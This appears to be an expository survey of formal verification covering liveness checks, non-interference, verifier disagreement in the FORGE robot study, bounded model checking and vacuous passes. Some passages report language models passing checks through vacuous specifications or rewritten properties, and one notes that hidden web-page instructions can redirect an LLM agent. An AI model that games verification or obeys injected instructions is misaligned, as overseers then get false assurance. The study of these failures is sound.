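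The election also shows why fairness matters. Two devices competing to become leader each choose a short or a long wait, and if they keep making the same choice, the election never ends. The specification includes the fairness assumption that they eventually choose differently. The translated check must therefore count a loop as a violation only if the assumption is met somewhere inside the loop.

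The equivalence breaks down for systems with infinitely many states. A counter that starts at 0 and increases forever never reaches −1, but it never repeats a state either. The safety check would therefore find no loop and would pass the false claim that the counter eventually reaches −1. One repair is to check a finite over-approximation of the system instead. A model that merges all the numbers from 0 upwards into one state contains a loop, so the check correctly fails. If a finite over-approximation passes, the two theorems together imply that the liveness property holds of the infinite system. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking for Infinite State Spaces* (Schuppan and Biere, 2005) treats the infinite case separately.

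The idea is simple enough to apply by hand. *Crediting where credit is due* (Cuoq, 2012) describes adding similar instructions to a C program so that a static analyser, Frama-C's value analysis, could check whether the program had a liveness property.

### Running two copies side by side

Non-interference requires that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. A verifier that examines one run at a time cannot check this property directly, but it can do so by examining one run of a program that contains two copies of the original. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) developed this technique in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*. The two copies have separate variables and receive the same public inputs, but their secrets may differ. The verifier has to prove that their public outputs agree at the end.

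For the password function, the public input is the guess and the secret is the stored password. To detect the timing leak, the function must also count its comparisons:

```
assume guess1 = guess2
(answer1, steps1) = compare(guess1, stored1)
(answer2, steps2) = compare(guess2, stored2)
assert if answer1 = answer2 then steps1 = steps2
```

The assertion fails for the version that stops at the first wrong byte, for example when the guess is "AAAA" and the stored passwords are "BBBB" and "ABBB". It holds for the repaired version because both copies always make four comparisons. The same deductive verifier that passed both versions for functional correctness can now reject the first and accept the second.

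Many tools for detecting leaks instead use type systems, which label each variable as secret or public. Reading notes on *Secure information flow by self composition* give an example of a program that such systems reject. Its first line copies the secret into the output, and its second overwrites the output with 0. A proof about two copies of the program can show that it is harmless, but such proofs may need a person's help because no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they leak.

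Comparing the two copies detects only leaks that the model represents. Without the step counter, the early-exit function would pass, and even with it, the proof covers comparisons in the source program, not running time on a processor. The check can also miss leaks when a program doesn't terminate. Suppose a program prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs right after printing its secret number. Anyone watching the output learns the secret, but neither copy reaches the end, so an assertion placed there can't fail. The verifier has to prove termination as well, or compare the outputs as they appear.

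Two copies are also not enough when a property requires a certain run to exist. The system that may output any bit does not leak, but two copies of it can output different bits, so the assertion fails. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) handles such properties by requiring a strategy that builds the second run step by step alongside the first. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (2021), Lamport and Schneider extend the use of copies to a larger class of hyperproperties, which they say includes all the security conditions they had seen.

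### Whether almost any proof rules out code injection

A 2026 essay, *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, argues that a weak property can establish resistance to code-injection attacks without a specification that lists them all. In a code-injection attack, an attacker sends input that the system ends up executing as a program. Attackers have found too many ways to do this for anyone to list every one.

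If a specification forbids at least one behaviour, and a verifier has proved that no input makes the system violate it, then no input can let an attacker inject and run arbitrary code. If one could, the attacker could inject a program that does the forbidden thing. The essay's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Even the specification "outputs only positive numbers" is enough to rule out arbitrary code execution, because injected code could output zero.

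The reasoning is valid, and it explains why verified systems can resist attacks their designers never thought of. Whether the conclusion applies to a real system depends on the level at which the proof holds. In a buffer overflow, input runs past the end of its array and overwrites nearby memory. If that memory holds instructions, the processor may execute the attacker's bytes. If it holds a return address, where the processor continues after a function ends, the attacker can chain fragments of the program's own code.

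Suppose the model M represents the program as source text, with fixed instructions and arrays that cannot overflow into one another. M cannot represent an injection, so no run of M contains one. A proof about M would be correct, but the compiled program could still be vulnerable. To exclude this attack, the proof has to hold for the machine code, on a model of the processor in which a stray write can reach return addresses and any instructions that the real hardware leaves writable.

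A source-level proof can also be enough if another theorem connects it to the machine code. The proof must first show that the program never writes outside its arrays. In C, such a write has no defined meaning, so even a correct compiler guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards. A verified compiler such as CompCert can then supply the theorem that the machine code refines the source. The proof or its stated assumptions must also cover anything else that can write to the program's memory, such as the operating system.

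But machine code is not always the right level. In an SQL injection, the attacker's text becomes a command to a database, which may run on another computer. A proof about the web application's machine code could cover every string the application sends and still not cover what the database does with those strings. M has to include the database's response, or the specification has to limit which commands the application may send. In general, M has to include every component that might treat the attacker's data as instructions.

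The library proofs that Claude wrote are about machine code. The property they establish is modest, but it rules out crashes, and arbitrary injected code could cause a crash. The proofs should therefore also rule out such injection for the inputs and the machine they cover, provided the processor model treats overwritten code and return addresses as real hardware would.

The injected code must also be powerful enough to do BAD. Suppose the adding service evaluates requests in a small scripting language, and a final step discards any result that isn't positive. An attacker who slips a script into a request might read other customers' data and return it encoded as a positive number. The service still outputs only positive numbers, so the proof is correct even though the attack succeeds. A specification that required the exact sum would rule out this attack, because the encoded data would be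 the wrong answer. The weak specification rules out only code that can bypass the final step.

This premise is more doubtful when the essay extends its argument from injected code to other kinds of interference. The essay gives the example of a shopping agent with a bug that keeps repeating the last order, and claims that the bug would violate even the specification "don't place an order that would exceed your credit-card spending limit". That is true if the agent places orders without checking the limit. But if the agent checks the remaining credit before each order, this bug, unlike arbitrary code, can't skip the check. The agent could then repeat an unwanted purchase until the credit ran out and stop without ever breaking the rule.

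By the essay's own account, specifications can overlook whole dimensions, such as leaks through timing, and its reassurance about learned components applies only where they are separate modules that the specification does not mention. That reassurance does not cover an agent whose decisions come from a language model. A web page with hidden instructions can redirect such an agent without changing its machine code. The attacker's text takes effect inside the neural network, so a proof that excludes code injection in the surrounding program would remain true while the agent followed the attacker's instructions.

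## What happens when several verifiers check the same program

If no theorem connects two properties, a developer can still check both by running a different verifier for each. Comparing the results also shows how much a pass from one verifier implies about the others. If verifiers could be ranked by strength, any program that passed the strongest would also pass the rest. This can be tested with FORGE, a system Wei and colleagues built for robot controllers, because three verifiers check every program it produces.

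### From one Java program to three models

In FORGE, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller from a set of requirements, using a restricted form of Java. The controller has a fixed set of modes, such as "moving" and "turning", and a function that selects the next mode when an event arrives. The restrictions exclude many modern Java features because the software that extracts the formal models recognises only certain code patterns.

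That software first parses the Java into a structured model. It uses this model to generate a Dafny file, in which each transition between modes has a contract, and a state machine in RoboChart, a modelling language for robot controllers. It then uses the state machine to generate a description for FDR4 in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems that interact through events. It also generates a second description, made up of states and operations, for Isabelle.

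Dafny checks each function separately against its contract. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for deadlock and for divergence, an endless series of internal steps during which the machine never responds to its environment. Isabelle must prove that every operation preserves the model's invariants, the conditions that must hold in every state, and that some operation can always run. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for the language model, which edits the Java and tries again. A separate audit looks for vacuous passes.

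Wei and colleagues used three published robots:

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drives a ground robot and turns at obstacles | Keeps an underwater vehicle from colliding | Searches for the source of a gas |
| Modes | 3 | 4 | 13, in two controllers |
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |

They ran the full loop five times on each robot. All 15 runs produced a program that passed every check, after two or three attempts. But a change made for one check could affect another. For instance, exposing more of a controller's state to satisfy a Dafny contract gave FDR4 more states to search.

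### Which tool catches which defect

Wei and colleagues summarise the division of labour in a table, which reads as follows in plainer words:

| Defect | Dafny | FDR4 | Isabelle | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transition breaks its contract | caught | missed | missed | Make the transition depend on a distinguishing event |
| Behavioural deadlock: a mode offers no event | missed | caught | missed | Give the mode an outgoing transition that an event triggers |
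| Divergence: internal events repeat forever | missed | caught | missed | Add an event trigger that breaks the cycle |
| Structural deadlock: no operation covers a state | missed | missed | caught | Add an idle step to that state |
| A state update breaks an invariant | missed | missed | caught | Change the update |
| There is nothing substantial to prove | missed | missed | missed | Generate a non-trivial obligation (the audit catches this) |

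A program can violate its contract and still pass weaker checks in other verifiers. Suppose a contract requires a controller to enter collision avoidance mode whenever an obstacle is near, but an earlier branch of the same function handles commands from a human operator. If an obstacle and a command arrive together, the earlier branch takes effect and the contract fails. The machine still moves to some mode, so FDR4 finds no deadlock, and Isabelle finds an operation that can run.

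The failed Dafny check shows that the contract and the code conflict, but not which one is wrong. The contract is too strict if the operator's command is supposed to take priority, but the code is dangerous if collision avoidance is supposed to override the operator.

### An empty mode and two meanings of deadlock

The Chemical Detector wanders about and analyses the air. One of its controllers, GasAnalysis, reads the sensors and sends the other controller commands to resume its walk, turn or stop. When GasAnalysis detects a dangerous concentration, it sends the stop command, enters a mode called Final and does nothing more. In an early version of the Java, the code for that mode was an empty block.

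This is the controller mentioned earlier that passed FDR4's check but not Isabelle's. It also passed Dafny's, because an empty block contains no transition and so has no contract to break. The unproved goal in Isabelle referred to the Final mode.

Whether this is a violation depends on the definition. Yan, Foster and Habli, who developed the proof method, call a machine deadlock-free if at least one operation can run in every state it can reach (*Automated Compositional Verification for Robotic State Machines using Isabelle/HOL*, 2023). GasAnalysis can reach Final, where no operation can run, so the model is not deadlock-free under this definition, and a more powerful prover would not have helped.

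The deadlock does not violate the designers' requirements. RoboStar's *Autonomous Chemical Detector*, which documents the original model, requires that GasAnalysis deadlock only when a stop event arrives. The robot is meant to stop once it has found dangerous gas.

Yan, Foster and Habli had to deal with the same final state in their own proof about GasAnalysis. They left the state machine unchanged and added an operation called Bypass to the formal model. Bypass can run only in the final state, so the proof still has to show that the machine can't get stuck anywhere else.

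In *Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL*, Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues (2026) put the exception into the definition instead, so that a machine deadlocks only if it gets stuck before reaching a final state. They proved in Isabelle that their formulation is equivalent to a CSP definition that permits successful termination. Isabelle can therefore prove deadlock freedom under a definition that a finished machine satisfies, and it failed in FORGE because of the definition used there.

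Wei and colleagues do not explain why FDR4 passed the empty mode, even though they say the typical deadlock it finds is a mode that offers no event. The CSP model probably treats Final as successful termination.

FORGE corrected this by having the language model add an idle step to Final, in which the controller responds to a clock tick by staying in Final. This makes little difference to the Java, because a call in that mode already left the controller there. In the extracted model, however, the machine now idles forever instead of terminating. RoboStar's own checks include an assertion that the Chemical Detector terminates, which the new model would probably fail.

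The case is good evidence that a program can pass two tools' checks without passing a third's, but much weaker evidence that the third tool made the robot safer.

### Fifteen programs that compiled and failed

To find out what the verifiers contributed, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment but withheld the verifiers' results from the loop. It now stopped as soon as the Java compiled, met the coding rules and translated into all three formal models. The verifiers still ran in the background, and each of the 15 final programs failed at least one of them. The run-by-run results give these totals:

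| Verifiers that failed | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny only | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Dafny and FDR4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Isabelle only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| FDR4 and Isabelle | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who used only Dafny would have reported 4 of these programs as verified, compared with 8 for FDR4 and 10 for Isabelle. Wei and colleagues describe machine-checked theorem proving as the most rigorous of the three kinds of evidence, yet Isabelle passed the most programs that another tool rejected. Its proofs were rigorous, but most of these programs had the properties it checked.

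The results rule out ranking the three verifiers so that passing a stronger one guarantees passing a weaker one. Isabelle passed 10 programs and Dafny passed 4, but no program passed both. FDR4 can't be ranked above or below either of them. Of the 8 programs it passed, 6 failed Dafny and 2 failed Isabelle, while the programs it rejected included 2 that had passed Dafny and 4 that had passed Isabelle's proof of deadlock freedom. The published results do not show whether FDR4 found a deadlock or a divergence in those 4.

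The benefit of using two tools would have depended on the pair. All 15 programs failed Dafny, Isabelle or both, while 2 passed both Dafny and FDR4, and 6 passed both FDR4 and Isabelle. No program failed only FDR4, but that doesn't show FDR4 is dispensable, because the experiment stopped before anyone repaired the other failures. A program that failed both Dafny and FDR4 could still have failed FDR4 after a repair that satisfied Dafny.

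### What the failure counts can support

A program that fails a verifier is not necessarily faulty, as the empty Final mode shows. Isabelle's failures on the Chemical Detector may include more such cases. The 15 failures therefore show that a program can compile and translate successfully yet fail a verifier, but not that 15 robots would have misbehaved.

The same caution applies to another headline result in the paper. Wei and colleagues asked for 30 programs, each in a single attempt with no feedback, and none passed every check. Eleven did not compile, so their failures are not evidence about verification. One more failed during translation.

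All 10 SRanger programs compiled but contained a name that collided with a reserved word, "clock". Dafny and Isabelle failed on all 10, while FDR4 passed them all. The collision is a problem in the generated files that doesn't affect how the robot moves, and a translator could have avoided it by renaming the variable. The other eight programs that first failed at a verifier were all for the Last Response Engine, and a name collision doesn't explain their failures.

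The collision probably did not cause the SRanger failures in the experiment without verifier feedback, since Isabelle passed all five of those programs. But the two experiments evidently started from different conditions. In the single-attempt test, none of the 10 Chemical Detector programs compiled. In the other experiment, four out of five compiled and translated on the first attempt. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what would happen in another project.

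The sample is also narrow. All three robots belong to the RoboChart family for which the translation was designed, and one language model wrote all the code. Five runs per robot are enough to show that the tools can disagree in each direction, but they give only a rough idea of how often they do.

FDR4's passes also depend on restricting the numbers in the model. FDR4 needs finite models, and Wei and colleagues limited variables that behave like yes-or-no values to the range 0 to 1. Yan, Foster and Habli had tried to check the Last Response Engine for deadlock with FDR using real-valued positions and speeds, but FDR does not support real numbers. FORGE's pass for this controller therefore applies to a model with simplified numbers.

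Such simplifications can matter, as RoboStar's work on the original Chemical Detector shows. Its modelling software allowed only −1, 0 and 1 as real numbers, but the model used angles such as 90 and 180. Allowing every whole number from −90 to 180 made the state space too large, so the team replaced the angles with four named directions. A revised version then met eight of the nine requirements.

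Further analysis showed that one of the robot's modes had become unreachable. Nobody had set the gas threshold, so the software had used 0, which made the machine terminate as soon as possible. Setting the threshold to 1 made the mode reachable and exposed another problem, an operation that might never finish. The earlier passes were correct for a threshold of 0, at which the robot could not enter that mode.

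The three FORGE checks share parts that nobody has proved correct. All of them depend on the same parsed Java, and the models for FDR4 and Isabelle both come from the same RoboChart state machine. If the translation to RoboChart dropped a transition, both tools would check a state machine without it.

The Dafny contracts are also generated from the Java, which limits the errors they can expose. If the requirements specified a safe distance of 10 metres and the language model wrote 1 metre in the Java, the contract would contain the same mistake. FORGE checks that each requirement has code assigned to it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this check cannot detect code that implements a requirement incorrectly.

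### One set of requirements, three tools

The FORGE verifiers received different properties by design. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) compares tools that were supposed to check the same properties. Its system, SpecVerify, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn written requirements into assertions in C code, which the bounded model checker ESBMC then checks. The paper compares SpecVerify's results with those of SLDV and NASA's CoCoSim, which check Simulink models, the block diagrams from which engineers generate such code.

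The test set had 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. SpecVerify and CoCoSim each settled 27, and SLDV settled 21. These figures must include requirements that the tools refuted, because the researchers could show only 12 of the 58 to be true. They showed another 17 to be false and left 29 undecided.

SpecVerify and CoCoSim had equal totals, but results varied by system. All three tools settled the 13 requirements of a finite state machine, which also supplied the training cases. SLDV settled all four requirements of a sensor monitor, while the other two tools each settled three. For a set of control-loop regulators, SLDV settled none of the ten requirements and the other two each settled five. No tool settled any of the four requirements for a small neural network.

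Some of the differences between the tools' results came from the model M. The sensor monitor receives three redundant readings and has to use the middle one. Its code computes their mean and picks the reading closest to it. This works in exact arithmetic, because the middle of three numbers is always at least as close to their mean as either of the others. CoCoSim, which used exact fractions, found no fault.

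The C program uses floating-point numbers with about seven significant digits. ESBMC modelled the resulting rounding and found a counterexample with readings of about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2.0 and 0.00000000023. The two small readings are lost to rounding when the program adds them to the largest one, and their computed distances from the mean are equal. The program then picks the smallest reading instead of 2.0.

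Wang and colleagues confirmed the error by running the code. An aircraft sensor is unlikely to report 10²⁴, but readings of 1, 2 and a billion would produce the same tie. The program could avoid the problem by comparing the readings directly, without computing a mean.

Other differences were in the assumptions A or the property P. For an airspeed monitor, the CoCoSim team had assumed that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero, a reasonable assumption that was not in the requirements and that Claude did not add. For one of the regulators, the same team had connected a signal to the constant 0 instead of to a step that adds 1, so their check ignored inputs above 50, and a pass would not have covered the cases the requirement was about.

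Claude also made mistakes. Its assertions were logically equivalent to the hand-written ones for 46 of the 58 requirements, and it swapped the assertions for two requirements. When ChatGPT wrote the assertions, ESBMC settled only 15 requirements, because 23 of the assertions contained errors. The verifier was the same both times, so the difference came from the assertions.

### Listed coverage and actual findings

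A developer choosing a combination of tools might start from a list of what each one covers. Li and colleagues compiled such a list for their electronic warfare software, which is written in C++. They found that all seven tools they examined covered most of the common memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. The tools differed mainly on five other properties:

| Property | Cppcheck | Frama-Clang | CN | Clang | Infer | IKOS | ESBMC |
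|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory leaks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No arithmetic overflow | some | yes | some | some | some | some | some |
| No unsafe library functions | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| No deadlock | no | yes | no | some | yes | no | yes |
| No race conditions | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

No single tool covers all five properties, although Frama-Clang and Cppcheck together would. "Deadlock" has a third meaning here, which is that program threads wait for one another indefinitely. A FORGE controller with no threads could be free of this kind of deadlock and still fail both FDR4's check and Isabelle's.

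Even compiling the list was difficult because the tools' documentation was incomplete and used inconsistent terms. The paper attributes the detection of deadlocks and races to IKOS in its text but to Infer in its table. Its separate survey of the tools agrees with the table.

Li and colleagues also ran five of the tools on a short program that decodes base64 text. The program had several known bugs. It could read and write outside its arrays, it copied its own name into a 20-character buffer without checking the length, and it never released some of its memory. According to the list, all five tools cover buffer overflows.

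Cppcheck and Infer reported nothing. Clang's analyser gave three warnings, one about the unsafe copy and two about memory leaks. IKOS gave 17, including several about array bounds, but missed the leaks. ESBMC reported one violation, in which the name to be copied was missing. It may have reported only one because model checkers often stop at the first violation they find.

A tool can therefore be listed as covering buffer overflows even if it only sometimes finds one, so a program may still contain overflows when Cppcheck and Infer report none. If IKOS reported nothing about an array access, that would be stronger evidence, since IKOS is built on abstract interpretation, but this rarely happens. On the full codebase, the static analysis tools together produced more than 160,000 reports, the vast majority of them from IKOS. About 40,000 concerned library code that the engineers had not written.

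## Bounds, assumptions and specifications that narrow a pass

A verifier can give a broad or a narrow pass for the same program, depending on how people set up the check. They may stop the search after a few steps, exclude some inputs or write a specification that requires very little. The tool reports success in the same words as it would after a thorough check.

### A search that stops at step 10

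Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. The tool builds one logical formula whose solutions are exactly the runs that violate the property within k steps. With s₀ for the first state of a run, s₁ for the second and so on, the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

Here I(s₀) means that the system can start in s₀, T(s₀, s₁) means that it can step from s₀ to s₁, and the final bracket means that P fails in at least one of the states. A solver looks for states that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they form a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, no run violates P within k steps.

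*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea for programs as Φ(τ) = E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ). E(τ) is true if the chosen loop bounds and the model of the program's environment allow the run τ. A violation outside those bounds can't make Φ true, so the solver can't find it.

Suppose a four-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 1 at every step, returning to 0 after 15. The property is that it never exceeds 10. With k = 10, the only run counts from 0 to 10, so the check passes. With k = 11, the run reaches 11 and the solver returns it as a counterexample. The first pass was correct, but it established only that the counter stays within its limit for the first ten steps.

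### Three ways to remove the bound

When a program's loops always finish, an unwinding assertion can show that the bound was large enough. The tool copies the loop body a fixed number of times and, after the last copy, adds an assertion that the loop has ended. If the assertion holds, no permitted run needs another iteration, so the bound has excluded none of them. A loop over a message of at most 20 bytes would fail this assertion with a bound of 10 and pass it with a bound of 20. The counter runs forever, so it would fail at any bound.

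A second method is to search to a completeness threshold, a depth at which a pass proves the property for all time. For a property that concerns one state at a time, like the counter's, it is enough to search as many steps as the system needs to reach its most distant state. The faulty counter needs 15 steps, and the pass with k = 10 missed its bug. If an engineer repairs the counter so that it returns to 0 after 10, it can reach only the values from 0 to 10, and a pass with k = 10 is then a proof.

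The threshold is hard to determine because it depends on which states the system can reach. The total number of states minus one is always a safe choice, but a single 32-bit variable can produce more than four billion states.

The third method, k-induction, needs no threshold. It has two parts:

- Base case: P holds in the first k states of every run.
- Inductive step: whenever P holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

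The base case covers the first k states, and the inductive step extends the result to every later state. The k states in the inductive step may lie anywhere in the system, including parts that no real run reaches.

For the repaired counter, k = 1 is enough to prove "never exceeds 10". The counter starts at 0, any value from 0 to 9 leads to a value of at most 10, and 10 leads back to 0. The weaker property "never equals 13" is harder to prove. With k = 1, the inductive step fails because 12 leads to 13, even though the counter never reaches 12. With k = 2, it fails because of the sequence 11, 12, 13. With k = 3, it succeeds because no value leads to 11. An engineer could also prove "never exceeds 10" first and derive "never equals 13" from it. The stronger property is easier to prove here because it lets the inductive step assume more.

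The faulty counter shows why the base case matters. With k = 12, the inductive step for "never exceeds 10" succeeds although the property is false. The counter can't stay at or below 10 for 12 states in a row, so no sequence meets the step's assumption and the step holds vacuously. The base case fails because the twelfth state is 11.

For some systems, k-induction cannot prove a true property P for any value of k. If the unreachable states include a loop on which P holds, with an exit to a state that violates P, a run can stay in the loop for any number of steps before leaving, so the induction step always fails. Requiring the k states to be distinct solves this for finite systems, although the necessary k may be very large.

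### Bounds and assumptions in 24 projects

Kolyakov and colleagues studied how programmers use two bounded model checkers, CBMC for C and Kani for Rust. They chose 12 projects for each tool from 457 candidates, favouring popular and mature ones, and collected 2,005 proofs. The projects include the FreeRTOS operating system kernel, the encryption library s2n-tls and Firecracker, which runs virtual machines.

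Each proof has a harness, a short program that gives a function arbitrary inputs, restricts them with assumptions, calls the function and asserts something about the result. One of the paper's examples again checks a function that adds one to x, and its harness assumes x is below 100, which excludes overflow.

Explicit loop bounds appeared in 54% of the proofs, and the median of the largest bound in each was only 2. These low bounds are less of a concern because all 24 projects enabled unwinding assertions. When such an assertion holds, every loop in the modelled runs finishes within the bound. The assumptions may still narrow what the proof covers, since a loop over a buffer finishes quickly if the harness permits only very short buffers. When the researchers reran the proofs, unwinding assertions failed in two proofs, so those bounds were too small. Loop invariants, which can cover any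 number of iterations, appeared in only three projects.

Input preconditions appeared in 63% of the proofs, usually just one per proof. In 31%, the programmers had also used simpler models in place of some functions that the code calls. A pass that uses such a model depends on the real function behaving as the model does.

The tools' default settings largely determined which built-in checks the projects used. The projects enabled 97% of CBMC's default checks and all of Kani's, but only 53% of CBMC's optional checks and none of Kani's. Only two of the 12 C projects checked for memory leaks. FreeRTOS lacked some of the current defaults because it used a version of CBMC that predated them. Two projects can therefore both pass CBMC even though it checked different properties in each.

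The researchers also measured which lines of code the proofs covered. The median proof covered 98% of the lines its harness could reach. Coverage of whole projects was much lower, and it fell as projects grew. The projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, but no project's proofs covered more than 264, so they covered at most about 2% of the functions in the largest project. Even full coverage means only that each line ran for some permitted input, and a harness can reach full coverage with a useless assertion.

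### Faulty harnesses that passed

Kolyakov and colleagues found errors in the specifications of 35 harnesses from ten projects. The property itself was wrong in 24 of them, and the other 11 had a mistake in a restriction on the inputs or in the condition under which an assertion applied.

One harness in s2n-tls was supposed to check that a function had combined two bytes into one number. With abbreviated names, the assertion was:

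```
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The programmer meant to compare the combined number with the stored result. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the line compares only `lo` with the result and then combines the answer with `hi`. If `hi` is 1 and `lo` is 0, the function should store 256. Suppose it stores 7 instead. The comparison gives 0, and combining that with 256 gives 256. C treats any nonzero number as true, so the assertion holds despite the error, and it tests the result only when `hi` is 0.

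The second example comes from x86_64, a Rust library for working with processors:

```
let p = addr != A || addr != B;   // A and B differ
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

This harness has one proof for addresses that should make the program panic (Rust's term for stopping with an error) and another for ordinary addresses. The second proof assumes that p is false. But every address differs from A or from B, so p is always true and no input meets the assumption. The proof therefore passes without checking any input.

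Of the 35 faulty harnesses, 34 passed, including all 21 that had one of the three kinds of error the paper illustrates with code. The third kind occurs in mlkem-native, an encryption library, where a contract was supposed to check that an array's contents had not changed. The contract saved the array's address instead of its contents, so it compared the array with itself.

The s2n-tls function may well store the right number despite the faulty harness, but the pass gives little reason to think so. There may be more such errors, because a language model did the initial search and a researcher reviewed only its output.

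### Detecting vacuous passes

The proof for ordinary addresses is a vacuous pass, because its assumptions left nothing to prove. The simplest way to detect one is to add an assertion that must fail, such as `assert(false)`, after the assumptions. If the verifier passes that assertion too, no run reaches it. Many tools also have a "cover" command, which searches for a run that reaches a given point or meets a given condition. For the rule "every request is followed by a grant", engineers would search for a run that contains a request, since a circuit that never receives one satisfies the rule trivially.

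A cover check searches for a run that reaches a given state. If the search is bounded and finds no such run, a longer one may still exist. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o repairs faulty circuit designs until a verifier proves them correct. For an eight-bit counter, k-induction proved every assertion, but the system also required a run in which the counter reached 255, which takes at least 256 clock cycles. The cover check searched fewer cycles, so in all five attempts the system classified the pass as vacuous and rejected a repair that Tran considers correct.

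Checking the assumptions also can't detect a weak assertion. The assumptions in the s2n-tls harness may be satisfiable, and runs do reach its assertion. Mutation, in which the engineer deliberately changes the program and reruns the proof, can reveal the problem. If the proof still passes, either the change didn't affect the program's behaviour or the specification doesn't constrain that behaviour. For example, the s2n-tls assertion would still hold if the function dropped the high byte, because it tests the result only when `hi` is 0, and that result would still be right.

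Tran used a known bug in this way to find a fault in the tools. Hardware engineers often keep assertions in a separate module and attach it to the design with a `bind` directive. The version of the Yosys software that Tran used silently discarded the attached module, so the solver received no assertions and the faulty design passed. When Tran put the same assertions directly into the design, the check failed with a counterexample.

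Mutation scores also need interpretation, because a mutant can fail verification for reasons unrelated to the contract. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a contract that a language model wrote for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. The contract covered only lowercase input and required only that the result lie between "A" and "Z". The verifier accepted it, as it would an empty one. An existing benchmark scores contracts by making 33 mutants of the method and counting how many fail verification. The empty contract still scored 0.09 out of 1, because the verifier could not prove a range check in mutated code.

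Smith, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *DUET*, had a GPT-5 agent verify ten properties of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared resource. The agent proved three, left six unproved and obtained a vacuous pass for one. With tools for running experiments, such as replaying counterexamples in simulation, it proved six, including a revised, non-vacuous version of the property that had passed vacuously. The test covered one small circuit with a single attempt at each property, so it shows that such repairs are possible but not how often they succeed.

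Another of the six successes is more ambiguous. The original property was that a device receives access only if it requests access in the same clock cycle. The proof failed because the circuit responds one cycle later. The agent rewrote the property to refer to requests in the previous cycle, and the proof passed. Smith and colleagues consider the original property mistaken, which is plausible for a circuit of this kind. But the agent had derived its description of the arbiter from the circuit, so the same procedure would have turned the delay into a requirement even if it had been a bug.

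### Specifications written by language models

A language model that writes both the specification and the proof can pass verification by writing a specification that requires very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured this in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), using a published method that has Dafny as an intermediate step in writing Python programs. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of the 164 short programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark ten times. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about the answer. On two harder benchmarks, about 10% and 11% of the accepted programs had a postcondition.

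The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example had no postcondition, only a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame reporting only the acceptance rate, and do not blame the method itself. The acceptance rate was a poor guide to correctness. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed them.

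Contracts without any content are much rarer when the prompt asks for a specification. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 contracts that the Rust verifier Verus had accepted together with their code. Four generation systems and five language models had written them for 762 tasks. Verus could prove only 104 of them trivial. In a more typical fault, the contract for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection required the result to have the right length but did not require it to belong to the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed [9].

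Each task also had a reference contract, which makes it possible to ask when a pass for the generated contract establishes the reference contract too. Two implications are enough:

- Reference precondition ⟹ generated precondition
- Generated postcondition ⟹ reference postcondition

If the reference contract permits an input, then by the first implication the generated contract permits it too, so the proof applies and the output meets the generated postcondition. By the second implication, the output also meets the reference postcondition. Verus proved both implications for 69.4% of the accepted contracts it could compare. The others are not necessarily weak, because the solver may have failed to prove implications that hold.

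Wang, Jiang and colleagues emphasise a lower figure of 42.3%, the share of accepted contracts that none of their checks flagged. That figure is too pessimistic for the present question because the checks also flagged contracts stronger than the reference. Their finding that 23.6% of accepted contracts failed at least one test on concrete inputs and outputs is also too pessimistic, because a contract can fail by admitting invalid inputs, which only makes the proof cover more cases. On average, the accepted contracts rejected 96% of the wrong outputs but only 77% of the invalid inputs.

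The code in that study came with the tasks. When the code may be wrong, a model can also copy its mistakes into the specification, as FORGE can when it generates contracts from Java. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. Three language models each wrote a specification for every program from its code and the contest's task description, without being told which programs were faulty. The verifier Frama-C then checked each program against the specifications written for it. A faulty program should fail this check if the specification is faithful.

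| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 6.9 |

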